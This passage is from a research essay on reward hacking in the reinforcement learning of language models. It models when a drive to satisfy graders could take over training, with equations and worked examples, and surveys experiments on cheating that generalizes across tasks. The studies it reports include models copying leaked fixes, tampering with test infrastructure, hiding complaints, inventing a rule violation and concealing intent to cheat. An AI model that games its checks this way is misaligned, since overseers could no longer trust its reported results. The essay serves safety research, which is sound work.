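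| A judge reused across tasks | A whole training run, and perhaps later ones | Its tastes, especially if the judge is a relative of the policy | Padding answers with whatever a checklist is likely to contain |
| The value used in the weight update | The whole training run | Very little, because it also depends on other attempts | Interfering with the training program itself |

The grader's score and the value used in the update can differ a lot. In *MiMo-V2.6*, for example, many coding tasks use a second grader that looks at all the attempts in a group side by side and ranks those that passed the tests, favoring precise and minimal repairs. The training program then moves some of the credit from the worse repairs to the better ones.

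Take four attempts whose tests give 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the second grader assigns a quality factor of 1 to a neat repair and 0.5 to a clumsy one. Multiplying gives 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75, less than the original total of 1. The program therefore multiplies both by 1/0.75, and the neat repair ends up with about +0.67 and the clumsy one with +0.33. (This leaves out a cap that the developers put on the rescaling.)

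Suppose the second grader detects that the agent copied the clumsy repair from a leaked solution and resets that attempt's reward to 0. The four rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Although the copied repair passed every test, its value in the update is −0.25, so training makes it less likely, just like the two attempts that failed.

The program can also deduct points from a successful attempt if it is much longer than other successful attempts at the same prompt. It withholds credit from the tokens of a faulty tool call, even if the attempt succeeds.

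A policy that aimed at the update value would benefit when its other attempts failed, because a success counts for +0.5 when half the group succeeds and +0.75 when it is the only success in four. The policy normally has no control over those attempts and no information about their results. The episode's grader and the reused judge are more practical targets because the policy can learn something about each of them within an episode.

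The distinction between the test suite's score and the update value resembles the one between the box and the camera in Cohen's thought experiment. As long as the two rise and fall together, training doesn't distinguish a policy that aims at one from a policy that aims at the other. A correction for copied solutions separates them, but only when the second grader detects the copying.

### Which premises of the classic argument survive?

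The classic argument assumed that the agent observes its reward. That assumption mostly doesn't hold for language models, since the policy normally receives no score. But the training program still compares attempts that, say, overwrite a test file with attempts that don't. Something like the experiment with the piece of paper can therefore take place across many attempts, although no single attempt contains the result. In distillation of the kind Motif used, there is no reward to observe.

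The argument also relied on one mechanism delivering the reward throughout. Within each run, this is true of the training program, which turns every score into changes to the same weights. It is less true of the graders. Test suites change from task to task, so what a model learns about one need not help on the next, although a judge may last for a whole run.

The way developers train these models does little to encourage planning for reward across episodes. An episode's score reinforces or discourages only the tokens in that episode. If a policy gave up points now to score better in later episodes, it would fall behind the other attempts in its group, and training would discourage the habit. Training would not discourage a long-range aim that didn't lower the current episode's score. Episodes are also becoming long enough for some planning within them to be useful. Motif's terminal tasks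 allow up to 100 turns or one hour, and an attempt in *MiMo-V2.6* averages roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. In an episode that long, an agent might well make up for a few early steps spent finding out how its work will be checked.

The last premise was that control of the channel still helps on later tasks. The environment is designed to prevent this. *MiMo-V2.6* describes general-agent tasks in which each attempt runs in its own sandbox, which the developers can restore to a fixed starting state, so an altered file disappears with the episode. The tendency to alter files can last, however, because it is in the weights.

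Shared services are different because a whole run can depend on one of them. Xiaomi's engineers had to restart the run for the larger MiMo model after its grader became unreachable over the network. An agent that could corrupt a service like that would gain on many tasks at once, much as the classic argument predicts, so developers try to prevent it. Xiaomi restricts network access from the containers in which coding agents work. Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished, works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and has no tools that could change the agent's work.

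Isolation takes persistent effort, though. Before training, Xiaomi's developers had a "hack agent" search their environments for weaknesses. It found many ways to cheat that they had never seen in practice. After each round of repairs it found more, until it could no longer find any. The examples they describe involve leaked solutions, not access to the training program.

### What variety removes, and what it leaves

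When graders vary, fixating on any one of them is less useful. A policy whose only goal was to pass software tests would have no guidance for making a web page that a judge ranks by appearance. But a policy could learn a separate rule for each kind of grader, and with a dozen or so kinds, it wouldn't need very many rules.

Few single descriptions of the rewarded behavior fit every episode. Three that do are solving problems well, doing what the prompt asks, and scoring well by whatever standard applies. Greater variety among graders rules out narrower descriptions but not these three. Whether training tends to produce one broad rule rather than a collection of narrow ones is a separate question.

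There is good evidence that varied training builds general competence. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved results in math and general reasoning. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training one policy with four versions of the software that connects a model to its tools, and testing it with three unseen versions. Its average success rate on a coding benchmark with those three rose from about 50 to 66 percent. However, we can't tell from these results whether the model became more competent or developed a drive to score well, since either would raise a benchmark score.

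Episodes where the three descriptions recommend different actions are more informative, and developers work to make them rare. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described the goal as making sure that a high reward means the model really solved the task. Xiaomi's developers revise or remove tests that enforce requirements missing from the task description. They also decided against training inside commercial coding tools. Those tools give the model many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, and the developers expected training there to leave "reward-unmeasured requirements to simply be ignored".

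Some gaps between what is rewarded and what is wanted remain in any case. Motif's chat grader gives 1.5 to a passing Korean answer of 600 tokens and 1.0 to a passing answer of 300, even if the user would have preferred the shorter one. A policy can learn to write answers of a certain length without representing the grader. Xiaomi's developers record a different sort of gap, in which agents installed a newer release of the program they were supposed to repair and copied the fix from it. Copying helps an agent pass the tests but defeats the purpose of the task, and the developers now give explicit instructions against it. In their final run, auditors confirmed cheating in fewer than 2 percent of attempts, and the training program gave those attempts no reward, but any cheating the auditors missed was still rewarded.

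## Does a wider variety of graders make a general drive more likely, or less?

Scoring well by whatever standard applies is one of the broad rules that a policy could still learn from varied training. It might learn this rule because knowing the grader can raise its score, and that gain is easy to calculate in a simple case.

### What it is worth to know the grader

Let x be the context, meaning everything the policy can see, and let a be an output it could produce. One of several graders will score the output, and grader g would give it the score r_g(x, a). The policy doesn't know which grader applies, though the context may contain clues. Its best choice is the output a that maximizes the expected score:

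Σ_g P(g | x) × r_g(x, a)

Each grader's score counts in proportion to the probability of meeting that grader in this context.

Suppose each coding task in a set has either a lax grader or a strict one. An honest solution passes either grader 60 percent of the time. A shortcut, such as code that handles only the examples in the prompt, always passes the lax grader and never passes the strict one. If q is the chance of a lax grader, the average reward is 0.6 for honest work and q for the shortcut, so the shortcut does better only when q is above 0.6.

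At q = 0.2, a policy that can't tell the graders apart does best by working honestly, which earns 0.60. A policy that can tell them apart would use the shortcut with the lax grader and work honestly for the strict one, earning 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

| Chance of a lax grader | Best choice without knowing | Its score | Score when the grader is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
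| 0.2 | Honest work | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | Honest work | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | Either | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | Shortcut | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1 | Shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

As long as honest work is the better default, the gain is the chance of a lax grader times the chance that honest work fails. At q = 0.2, the gain is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If practice raised the success rate of honest work to 90 percent, the gain would shrink to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

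Variety makes it more useful to know which grader is present only when the graders disagree about which output is best. Two graders that disagree are enough, but a policy gains nothing by distinguishing between a thousand test suites that all reject the same shortcut.

### Habits can do the same job

The policy can get this gain without reasoning about graders. Suppose a test file is visible in the workspace in 90 percent of tasks with a lax grader and 10 percent of tasks with a strict one, and that q is again 0.2. Lax tasks with a visible file make up 0.18 of all tasks, and strict tasks with one make up 0.08. When the file is visible, the chance of a lax grader is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 percent. That is above 60 percent, so taking the shortcut gives a higher expected reward. Using it only when the file is visible earns 0.18 on those tasks and 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.444 on the rest, for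 a total of 0.624.

Training can produce this rule without the policy estimating any probabilities. While the shortcut is still rare, a group of attempts at one prompt has an average score of about 0.6, so an attempt that uses the shortcut scores 0.4 above average under the lax grader and 0.6 below it under the strict one. Over all the tasks, the average push on the shortcut is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.40, so training discourages it. On tasks with a visible file, the average is about +0.09, so training encourages the shortcut there, and the policy learns a habit tied to the file.

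Another policy might notice the file, infer that the grader is probably lax, and choose the shortcut for that reason. It would take the same actions and earn the same 0.624. If the file were visible but the prompt mentioned that an engineer would read the code afterward, this policy would probably do honest work, while the one acting from habit would still take the shortcut.

The expected-score formula therefore describes how a well-trained model behaves, but not what kind of computation produces that behavior. The kind of computation depends on which ones arise first during training and which ones training strengthens fastest.

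### Turner's case against a drive for reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these usually don't include thoughts about reward. One example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing the trash, the bin and its own movements, so the button press strengthens rules like "if there is trash in the center of view, grab it".

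Later, the robot may become capable enough to understand the button. But it has never acted to get the button pressed, so training has never strengthened that motive. If the robot has come to care about putting trash away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually make it care about the button instead.

Turner thinks we can't conclude that training will produce agents that want reward just because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it didn't produce creatures that aim at fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors reaching red objects as strongly as it favors getting reward.

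Varied graders weaken this last point, because mazes, sonnets and software repairs have no red object in common. In the original essay, Turner anticipated that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, while strengthening each task-specific structure only in its own narrow context. Turner answered that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and that seeking reward is only one motive that could lead an agent to do them.

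The argument's assumption that an agent learns about reward only after forming other motives has held up less well. Language models have usually read about reward, tests and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen thoughts about graders from the start. Turner acknowledged this in December 2025 and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect standard reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

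Turner's essay also covers only some reward-seeking agents, those that would reliably choose reward over a completed task if they could have only one. A policy that considers its grader in order to pass a test, but would never tamper with the scoring program, could be reward-seeking without being the kind of agent Turner doubts.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from a similar view of training but find more reason to expect a general motive. In their behavioral selection model, also from December 2025, a "cognitive pattern" is any computation in the network that influences its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it promotes cause training to strengthen it. They predict which patterns will end up in control by considering what each would do during training and how much that behavior would help it persist.

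Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A general motive to seek reward would do well here. A patchwork of motives would do well too, as long as training balanced them properly: one for passing correct tests, another for passing mistaken tests and a third for pleasing the reward model. The same reasoning favors other motives related to reward-seeking, such as wanting to be deployed. During training, the general motive and the ideal patchwork would produce identical behavior.

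When training adds a new environment, the patchwork has no motive suited to it yet, but the model may already know enough to work out what would score well. If it does, a general drive to do whatever scores well leads to good actions immediately. The attempts it influences outscore the others, so training strengthens it, and does so again with each new environment, while each patch grows only where it applies. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn to predict text. Training strengthens a general pattern more than the memory of a single passage, because the pattern helps predict many passages.

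They also describe how the argument could fail. Training might include so few kinds of incentive that a separate motive for each would be enough. Developers might, for instance, use one reward model, test suites and a handful of other scoring methods. The reported training of large models is fairly close to this, with many tasks but only a dozen or so kinds of grader. Habits are also quick to apply, while working out what a grader rewards takes time. On the other hand, a network may need fewer parameters to store one general motive than many specific ones.

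Mallen and Shlegeris treat selection as one influence among several. A pattern that would score well may never appear during training, and an early penalty for one trick could keep the policy from trying a better version of it. So their disagreement with Turner is largely about measurable quantities: how often a policy thinks about its grader at the start of training, how much this helps, and how broadly the resulting behavior generalizes.

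### Meinke's toy model

Alexander Meinke, who supervised the study of reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues, turns these quantities into equations in *Physics of RL* (2026). The model divides attempts into two kinds. In some, the policy reasons about how to get reward and acts on it. In the others, it relies on local skill. The expected reward in an environment is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, s is the success rate of attempts that use it, and l is the success rate of local skill. If p is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.3, then R is 0.303. The difference s − l is called the skill gap.

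Each of the three numbers is a sigmoid of a hidden variable. A sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so that z = 0 corresponds to 0.5 and z = −4.6 to about 0.01. Training moves the hidden variables in whatever direction increases R. Call them z for p, x for s and y for l. Differentiating R gives the direction and relative size of each change in a single environment:

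- z changes in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − l)
- x changes in proportion to p × s(1 − s)
- y changes in proportion to (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

Reward-seeking reasoning becomes more common while it scores higher than local skill, and less common otherwise. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy practices it, so a policy that rarely thinks about graders gets only slightly better at reward-seeking while its local skill improves quickly. Both skills can eventually reach a success rate of 1, so a policy can perform perfectly without reward-seeking.

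With a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting ahead, if local skill is slow to catch up, or by starting level and improving much faster with practice. Meinke calls the speed of improvement "learnability".

When a model trains in many environments, a change learned in one partly carries over to the others. The reasoning, the skill at using it and the local skill can each transfer to a different degree. For each of these, if all N environments are alike and pass on a fraction c of each change to one another, the learning rate is multiplied by 1 + c(N − 1). Adding environments then has the same effect as changing the learning rates in a single environment, and the result depends mainly on which of the three rates grows the most.

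Meinke examines a case in which reward-seeking starts with a lead, the reasoning transfers well and local skill hardly transfers. The critical diversity, which is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins, increases as the starting value of p falls. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Even a very rare habit of thinking about reward can therefore take over if there are enough environments.

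A second set of simulations made the environments unequal. Each environment had a position in an abstract space, and learning transferred more easily between nearby environments. Learning rates and starting skills varied at random. Meinke tried three arrangements of the space, with up to 10,000 environments, and found a similar relationship in all three.

### How many environments would it take?

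A simplified version of the model can be solved exactly. The figures that follow are a new calculation and not results from Meinke's post. Hold s fixed at 0.6 and start l at 0.3. Let reward-seeking reasoning transfer between environments at a rate of 0.1, let local skill not transfer at all, and give both the same basic learning rate. The equations become

- rate of change of z = [1 + 0.1(N − 1)] × p(1 − p)(0.6 − l)
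- rate of change of y = (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

In one environment with p at 0.01, the first rate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003, and the second is 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.208. The rate for local skill is about seventy times higher, mostly because the model practices it in 99 of every 100 attempts. Reward-seeking has to spread before l reaches 0.6, because its lead disappears at that point.

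Dividing the first equation by the second removes time from the problem. Integrating then gives

[1 + 0.1(N − 1)] × 0.822 = F(final p) − F(starting p), where F(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) − 1/p

The 0.822 is the integral of (0.6 − l) / (l²(1 − l)²) as l goes from 0.3 to 0.6. A takeover here means that p reaches 99 percent by the time local skill catches up. If p starts at 1 percent, the right side is 3.585 + 104.595 = 108.18, so the bracket must be about 131.6 and N about 1,307. If p starts at 0.1 percent, the right side is about 1,010.5, and N is about 12,280.

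| Environments | Share of reward-seeking attempts when local skill catches up, starting from 1 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 percent |
| 100 | 1.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 5.3 percent |
| 1,200 | 24 percent |
| 1,250 | 62 percent |
| 1,307 | 99 percent |

The change is abrupt. A developer who measured p at 100 environments and again at 1,000 would see it rise by about four percentage points and might not expect a takeover at 1,300.

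The right side of the equation is mostly 1 divided by the starting p, so a starting p one-tenth as large requires nearly ten times as many environments. Rare reasoning becomes more common slowly because few attempts contain it, so training seldom strengthens it, and because the sigmoid turns each change in z into a tiny change in p when p is near zero. Together, these effects make p grow at a rate roughly proportional to p squared while it is small.

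Geodesic's related analysis, *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, describes this kind of process as "rich-get-richer", meaning that what a model eventually learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first. The probability that a real model reasons about graders when reinforcement learning begins is unknown, though it is probably not zero. The o3 training snapshots that Højmark and colleagues studied did so without being asked, but they came from partway through reinforcement learning, so they don't show how common such reasoning was at the beginning.

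The takeover in this calculation would not last, because s is fixed at 0.6. The few attempts that still use local skill would slowly raise l above that, and p would fall again. In Meinke's full model, s can also improve. Once nearly all attempts involve reasoning about reward, that skill gets nearly all the practice and can keep its lead.

The result doesn't depend on giving the policy more total training. If a fixed number of attempts per hour is divided among N environments, every learning rate falls by a factor of N, so training takes longer but has the same outcome.

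### When ordinary skill transfers too

If local skill also transfers at 0.1, both equations have the same factor, 1 + 0.1(N − 1), which cancels when one is divided by the other. By the time local skill catches up, p has risen from 1 percent to only about 1.008 percent, whether there is one environment or a million. Variety no longer gives an advantage because additional environments speed up both kinds of learning equally.

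Much weaker transfer of local skill would also prevent a takeover. As N grows, the ratio of the two factors approaches the ratio of the two transfer rates, and a takeover from 1 percent needs a ratio of about 132. If reasoning transfers at 0.1 and local skill transfers at more than about 0.00076, adding environments will never produce a takeover. With local skill at 0.001, a hundredth of the rate for reasoning, p levels off at about 5 percent.

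These cutoffs apply to the simplified case, where s is fixed. Meinke also considers the case where skill at reward-seeking transfers between environments, so that learning to satisfy one grader makes the policy better at satisfying others. If this skill transfers better than the reasoning does, and local skill transfers worse, every added environment favors reward-seeking. Experiments that train models on exploits and test them in other environments provide more direct evidence on this than the toy model.

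In the simulations with unequal environments, Meinke found that reward-seeking increased with diversity if it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skill. That condition is looser than in the symmetrical case, where diversity has no effect if the two transfer equally well. The inequality may explain the difference, because an environment where reward-seeking happens to start out common, or to help a lot, could spread it to the rest.

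"Diversity" could also mean either the number of environments or how much their graders differ, and the model includes only the first, as N. Adding graders unlike the existing ones could reduce the transfer of reasoning as well as of skill. A policy that has learned to think about hidden software tests may not think any more often about what a rubric judge rewards. If the reasoning spreads only among similar graders, 1,300 environments with similar tests might produce a drive to satisfy tests, while the same number divided among a dozen kinds of grader might produce no such drive.

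A reader of the post raised a related difficulty. Skills that have nothing to do with graders, such as arithmetic, can generalize just as reward-seeking can. The term "local skill" is therefore somewhat misleading. In the model, it covers every way of scoring well that doesn't involve thinking about reward, including careful checking, breaking a problem into parts, and other abilities that should help almost anywhere.

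### How far does ordinary skill travel?

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *RLVE*. They built 400 environments, each a program that generates problems, such as sorting a list, finding an integral or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They set aside 50 environments as a test and drew 50 problems from each. From the rest, they made training collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each collection containing all the smaller ones.

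They trained four models on each collection with the same setup. One had seven billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained to reason, using examples or reinforcement learning. All four were more accurate on the 50 unseen environments when trained on larger collections. A shortage of data doesn't explain the difference, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems.

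This is strong evidence against the assumption that local skill doesn't transfer, at least for puzzles and mathematics. Accuracy alone can't rule out that the models were also learning to think about graders. But better general reasoning is the simpler explanation, because the problems state their goals completely and the graders mostly check whether the answer meets them, so thinking about the grader would have added little.

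The scoring rules in these environments do reward some habits. One counting task divides the smaller of the model's answer and the correct count by the larger, then raises the result to the tenth power to get the score. If the correct count is 100, an answer of 90 scores about 0.35, while an unreadable answer scores −1. A policy could learn to always give a readable number of about the right size without learning why this scores well. Several other environments also give −1 for unreadable answers, so the habit of giving readable ones would help there too.

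Results from office work are more mixed. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built simulated business tasks from reusable parts, such as a mail application, a set of invoices and a rule about which invoices need approval. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 1,516 of these environments. The grader returned 1 or 0 depending on the final state of the records. They then tested the model on the 600 workflows in AutomationBench, which share no application with the training environments.

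The model passed 37.6 percent of the held-out tasks before this training. By the fortieth update, it was passing between 38.3 and 41.3 percent, and it stayed in that range while its training reward kept rising. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned what would transfer and then went on fitting its training environments.

The held-out gain is uncertain. Of 18 comparisons between a trained checkpoint and the original model, only one was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A pass rate near 40 percent on 600 tasks has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small gain later in training.

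Together, the two studies suggest that some local skills transfer widely, perhaps mostly early in training, while others help only where the policy learned them. Early on, variety should benefit ordinary competence at least as much as it benefits reasoning about graders. If the policy learns the widely useful skills first, what it has left to learn is closer to Meinke's case, in which local lessons don't transfer and a general approach to graders might have an advantage.

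The later gains in LegoEnv don't show that this happened, because they could reflect knowledge of particular applications, habits suited to particular checks, or reasoning about the checks. A general ability to satisfy graders would probably have raised the AutomationBench score too, so the flat score is weak evidence that this ability did not increase much.

LegoEnv also shows that a collection can have many environments but little variety in grading. Every condition in its graders specifies a type of record, a filter and the number of records that should match, and one program evaluates them all. A policy that understood this format would know something useful about every environment in the collection.

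Faults in graders give a model a more direct reason to think about the graders. In one round of construction, a capable model failed all eight attempts in 1,324 of 4,662 environments. In about half of those, the grader required something that neither the request nor the business rule mentioned. A policy good at guessing hidden requirements might pass in these environments, where an honest reading of the task could not reliably do so. After repairs, the share of environments with at least one success rose from 71.6 to 88.3 percent. Repairs like these reduce the skill gap that reward-seeking depends on without reducing the number of environments.

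A side effect of LegoEnv shows that models can learn a broad lesson that isn't about graders. Jiang and colleagues separately trained two weaker models to imitate successful attempts. Both then scored five to eight percentage points lower on a test that requires declining to make an unsuitable tool call. Every request in the training environments had called for at least one change to the records, so the models had never seen an example in which doing nothing was right. Variety in applications and rules didn't prevent the decline, because none of the environments included such an example.

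### What thinking about the grader costs

*Physics of RL* assigns no disadvantage to reward-seeking reasoning itself. A reader objected that this omission is important, because thinking about the grader takes tokens and developing the ability to do so takes training. Meinke acknowledges in the post that the claim that reward-seeking is always advantageous assumes a capable model, a reward it can infer, and no penalty for long reasoning. Some developers, including Xiaomi, do penalize long reasoning.

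In the simplified calculation, even a small penalty on reward-seeking slows its takeover considerably. Starting from 1 percent, reward-seeking needs about 1,300 environments to take over. Deducting 0.1 from every reward-seeking attempt, which lowers its net success rate to 0.5, raises that number to about 2,800. Deducting 0.2 raises it to about 10,600.

The same reader pointed out that learning separate skills for many environments also takes a lot of resources, which can favor a general motive. If one way of thinking about graders achieved the same performance with fewer resources, training might converge on it no matter how rare it was at first.

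The reader's other objection was that reward-seeking may depend on local skill. A policy that correctly guesses that hidden tests are thorough still has to write a correct program. If thinking about the grader mostly adds to a skill the policy needs anyway, training may do better to improve that skill. Meinke's equations assume that progress in one skill doesn't help the other, which the post calls unrealistic. A footnote suggests a better version, in which local skill improves reward-seeking attempts but reward-seeking doesn't improve local skill. Meinke expects that change to make reward-seeking more likely, since local skill could no longer simply catch up.

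The two-grader example helps reconcile these views. A policy that identifies the grader passes every lax one and relies on its local skill for the strict ones, so its success rate is q + (1 − q) × l, which is q × (1 − l) higher than with local skill alone. With q = 0.2, this lead is 0.14 when local skill succeeds 30 percent of the time, 0.08 at 60 percent and 0.02 at 90 percent. If identifying the grader carries no penalty, the lead remains as long as local skill sometimes fails, which is consistent with Meinke's footnote. If it carries a penalty of 0.05, identifying the grader stops being worthwhile once local skill succeeds more than 75 percent of the time, which is consistent with the objection.

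Developers tend to keep policies below that point by choosing tasks at the edge of the policy's ability. In RLVE, an environment starts to generate harder problems once the policy solves 90 percent of the current hardest ones. For reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues chose environments that the model had solved in one to six of eight attempts, plus 220 that it had never solved. These choices make training efficient, but honest work keeps failing fairly often, so the policy could still benefit from knowing the grader if any of the graders are lax.

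### How the theory could be tested

Meinke considers it hopeless to test the theoretical model on existing large training runs, because nobody can examine its assumptions one at a time there. The post proposes smaller experiments in which researchers control the main quantities. They would choose environments where thinking about reward gives a language model an advantage, or create that advantage by finetuning. They would then finetune the language model to think about reward often enough for a short training run to reinforce it.

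The researchers would first train on one environment at a time to see whether reward-seeking grows along the predicted curve and whether a larger skill gap speeds it up. They would test on the remaining environments to measure how far the reasoning and each kind of skill transfer. Finally, they would train on increasingly large sets of environments. If Meinke's hypothesis is right, a model trained on a larger set should need less initial encouragement before reward-seeking takes over.

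## When a model learns to exploit many graders, what carries over to new ones?

Meinke's proposed experiments would control each quantity in the toy model separately. Since 2024, researchers have run simpler experiments in which they train a model on tasks where it can score highly by cheating, then test it on unfamiliar tasks that allow other kinds of cheating. If it cheats more often on those tasks than it did before training, something has carried over. That could be a set of tricks, a greater willingness to use tricks it already knew, or a general drive to satisfy the grader.

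*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes one of the broadest of these experiments. The models learned to cheat on a varied set of coding tasks, and they also cheated more on unfamiliar coding tasks. On other kinds of tasks, cheating increased inconsistently. The models showed almost no other bad behavior, although earlier experiments had given reason to expect some.

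### From flattery to faulty tests

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues asked whether models that learn mild forms of gaming, such as flattery, go on to tamper with their own reward. Højmark and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to seize the reward process.

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, measured transfer between eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The four training sets rewarded minor faults, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or picking the answer the grader had said would earn the most points. The four test sets offered opportunities for more serious faults. In one, the model could choose code that passed a faulty test over code that worked. In another, it was sorting someone's email and could hide a complaint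 about its own conduct.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five answers to each training question, and the researchers finetuned it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, it exploited the test sets 2.6 times as often on average. Exploitation rose by 19 percentage points on the code questions but only 1 point on the emails. The model also reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that training on several exploitable tasks most strengthens the kinds of reasoning that help in all of them. Meinke later described much the same process with equations.

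The questions in these experiments listed the exploit as one of the answers, so the model never had to search for it. At least half of the training questions in every experiment were exploitable, a far higher share than in ordinary training. In a control for a related experiment, finetuning on answers from a well-behaved model also increased cheating in most settings, perhaps because it weakened the model's safeguards. Some of the increase in cheating after training on exploits may therefore have causes other than the exploits.

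Mia Taylor and colleagues used a wider range of tasks in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They finetuned models on short conversations in which an assistant games a stated scoring method. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". Yudelson and Ivanov report that the models also gamed unseen tasks, including more realistic ones and ones with worse exploits, and that some became misaligned in other ways.

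*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. The model's rate of cheating then rose from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where a higher score required causing significant harm.

It is hard to tell from these studies whether a model has become better at cheating or more inclined to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* comes closer to separating the two. EleutherAI finetuned models on 13 types of coding exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B each exploited about 35 percent of the test problems. When it didn't ask, gpt-oss-20b still exploited about 25 percent, and Qwen fewer than 5 percent.

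The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but without being asked, gpt-oss-20b used about 70 percent of that ability (25 out of 35) and Qwen used less than 15 percent. In the toy model's terms, they differed much more in their probability of trying to exploit a grader than in their skill at it. So the same training examples can produce an inclination to cheat in one model and hardly any in another.

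### When cheating on tests spreads to other behavior

Finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior more broadly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reinforcement learning could also cause it.

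The researchers trained models in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, which they had left open to three exploits. Because Anthropic reportedly found it hard to get its model Claude to discover exploits unaided, the researchers described them in the prompt or taught them through synthetic document finetuning. This method changes what a model believes by training it on invented articles, papers and blog posts that treat a claim as true. Yudelson and Ivanov summarize the results as strong and consistent. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work.

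Three measures prevented this: stopping the cheating itself, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but its behavior elsewhere changes little.

A model trained with permission to cheat can use the same exploits and earn the same scores as one trained without it, so the scores alone can't explain why only the model without permission becomes misaligned. A common explanation is that a model rewarded for something it considers wrong learns that it is the kind of model that does wrong, while cheating with permission doesn't imply this. If this is right, what carries over depends partly on how the model interprets its own cheating.

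The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to reproduce the results with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 and two gpt-oss models on competitive programming problems with the same three exploits. Some runs described the exploits in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. Others relied on about 70,000 synthetic documents.

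Most of the models learned to cheat, though both gpt-oss models failed to when given only the documents. Misalignment was much less consistent. The most misaligned documents-only run had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 percent across the tests, and most of that came from one scenario. In that scenario, the model works for a trading firm that will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model invented a violation in 65 percent of trials. Only 2.5 percent of its answers to standard questions about its views and wishes were misaligned.

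The inoculation results were also unclear. A reader pointed out that the prompt asking the model to cheat had produced the most misalignment on average, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. Golechha and colleagues replied that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to exploit them. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never cheated. At least one independent study has therefore replicated the effect of inoculation prompting, though with only one model and one environment.

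### Learning to cheat without being told how

Yudelson and Ivanov wanted to know what a model learns when nobody tells it that exploits exist. They trained gpt-oss-120b (the larger version of gpt-oss-20b) and Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) by reinforcement learning alone, without synthetic documents or hints.

Some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments were existing coding tasks that were already exploitable or had been edited to be. They built others to require many different exploits. Earlier studies had generally used one to three tricks that worked on every problem, so a model could memorize a trick and ignore the task. Yudelson and Ivanov expected broader transfer if the model had to work out how to cheat each time.

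The models partly defeated this plan. In one environment, the testing method changed from problem to problem, and the designers believed that no single exploit could beat every method. Both models found one by tampering with basic software that the tests depended on. With a universal exploit like this, a model gets the benefits of satisfying every grader without having to understand any of them. This exploit didn't become the most common, but Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training.

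The two models cheated differently. Gpt-oss-120b usually thought about the problem, wrote something like "let's cheat", and then considered at length how to do it. Kimi K2.5 never wrote that it was going to cheat, even when it took several steps to access the test files.

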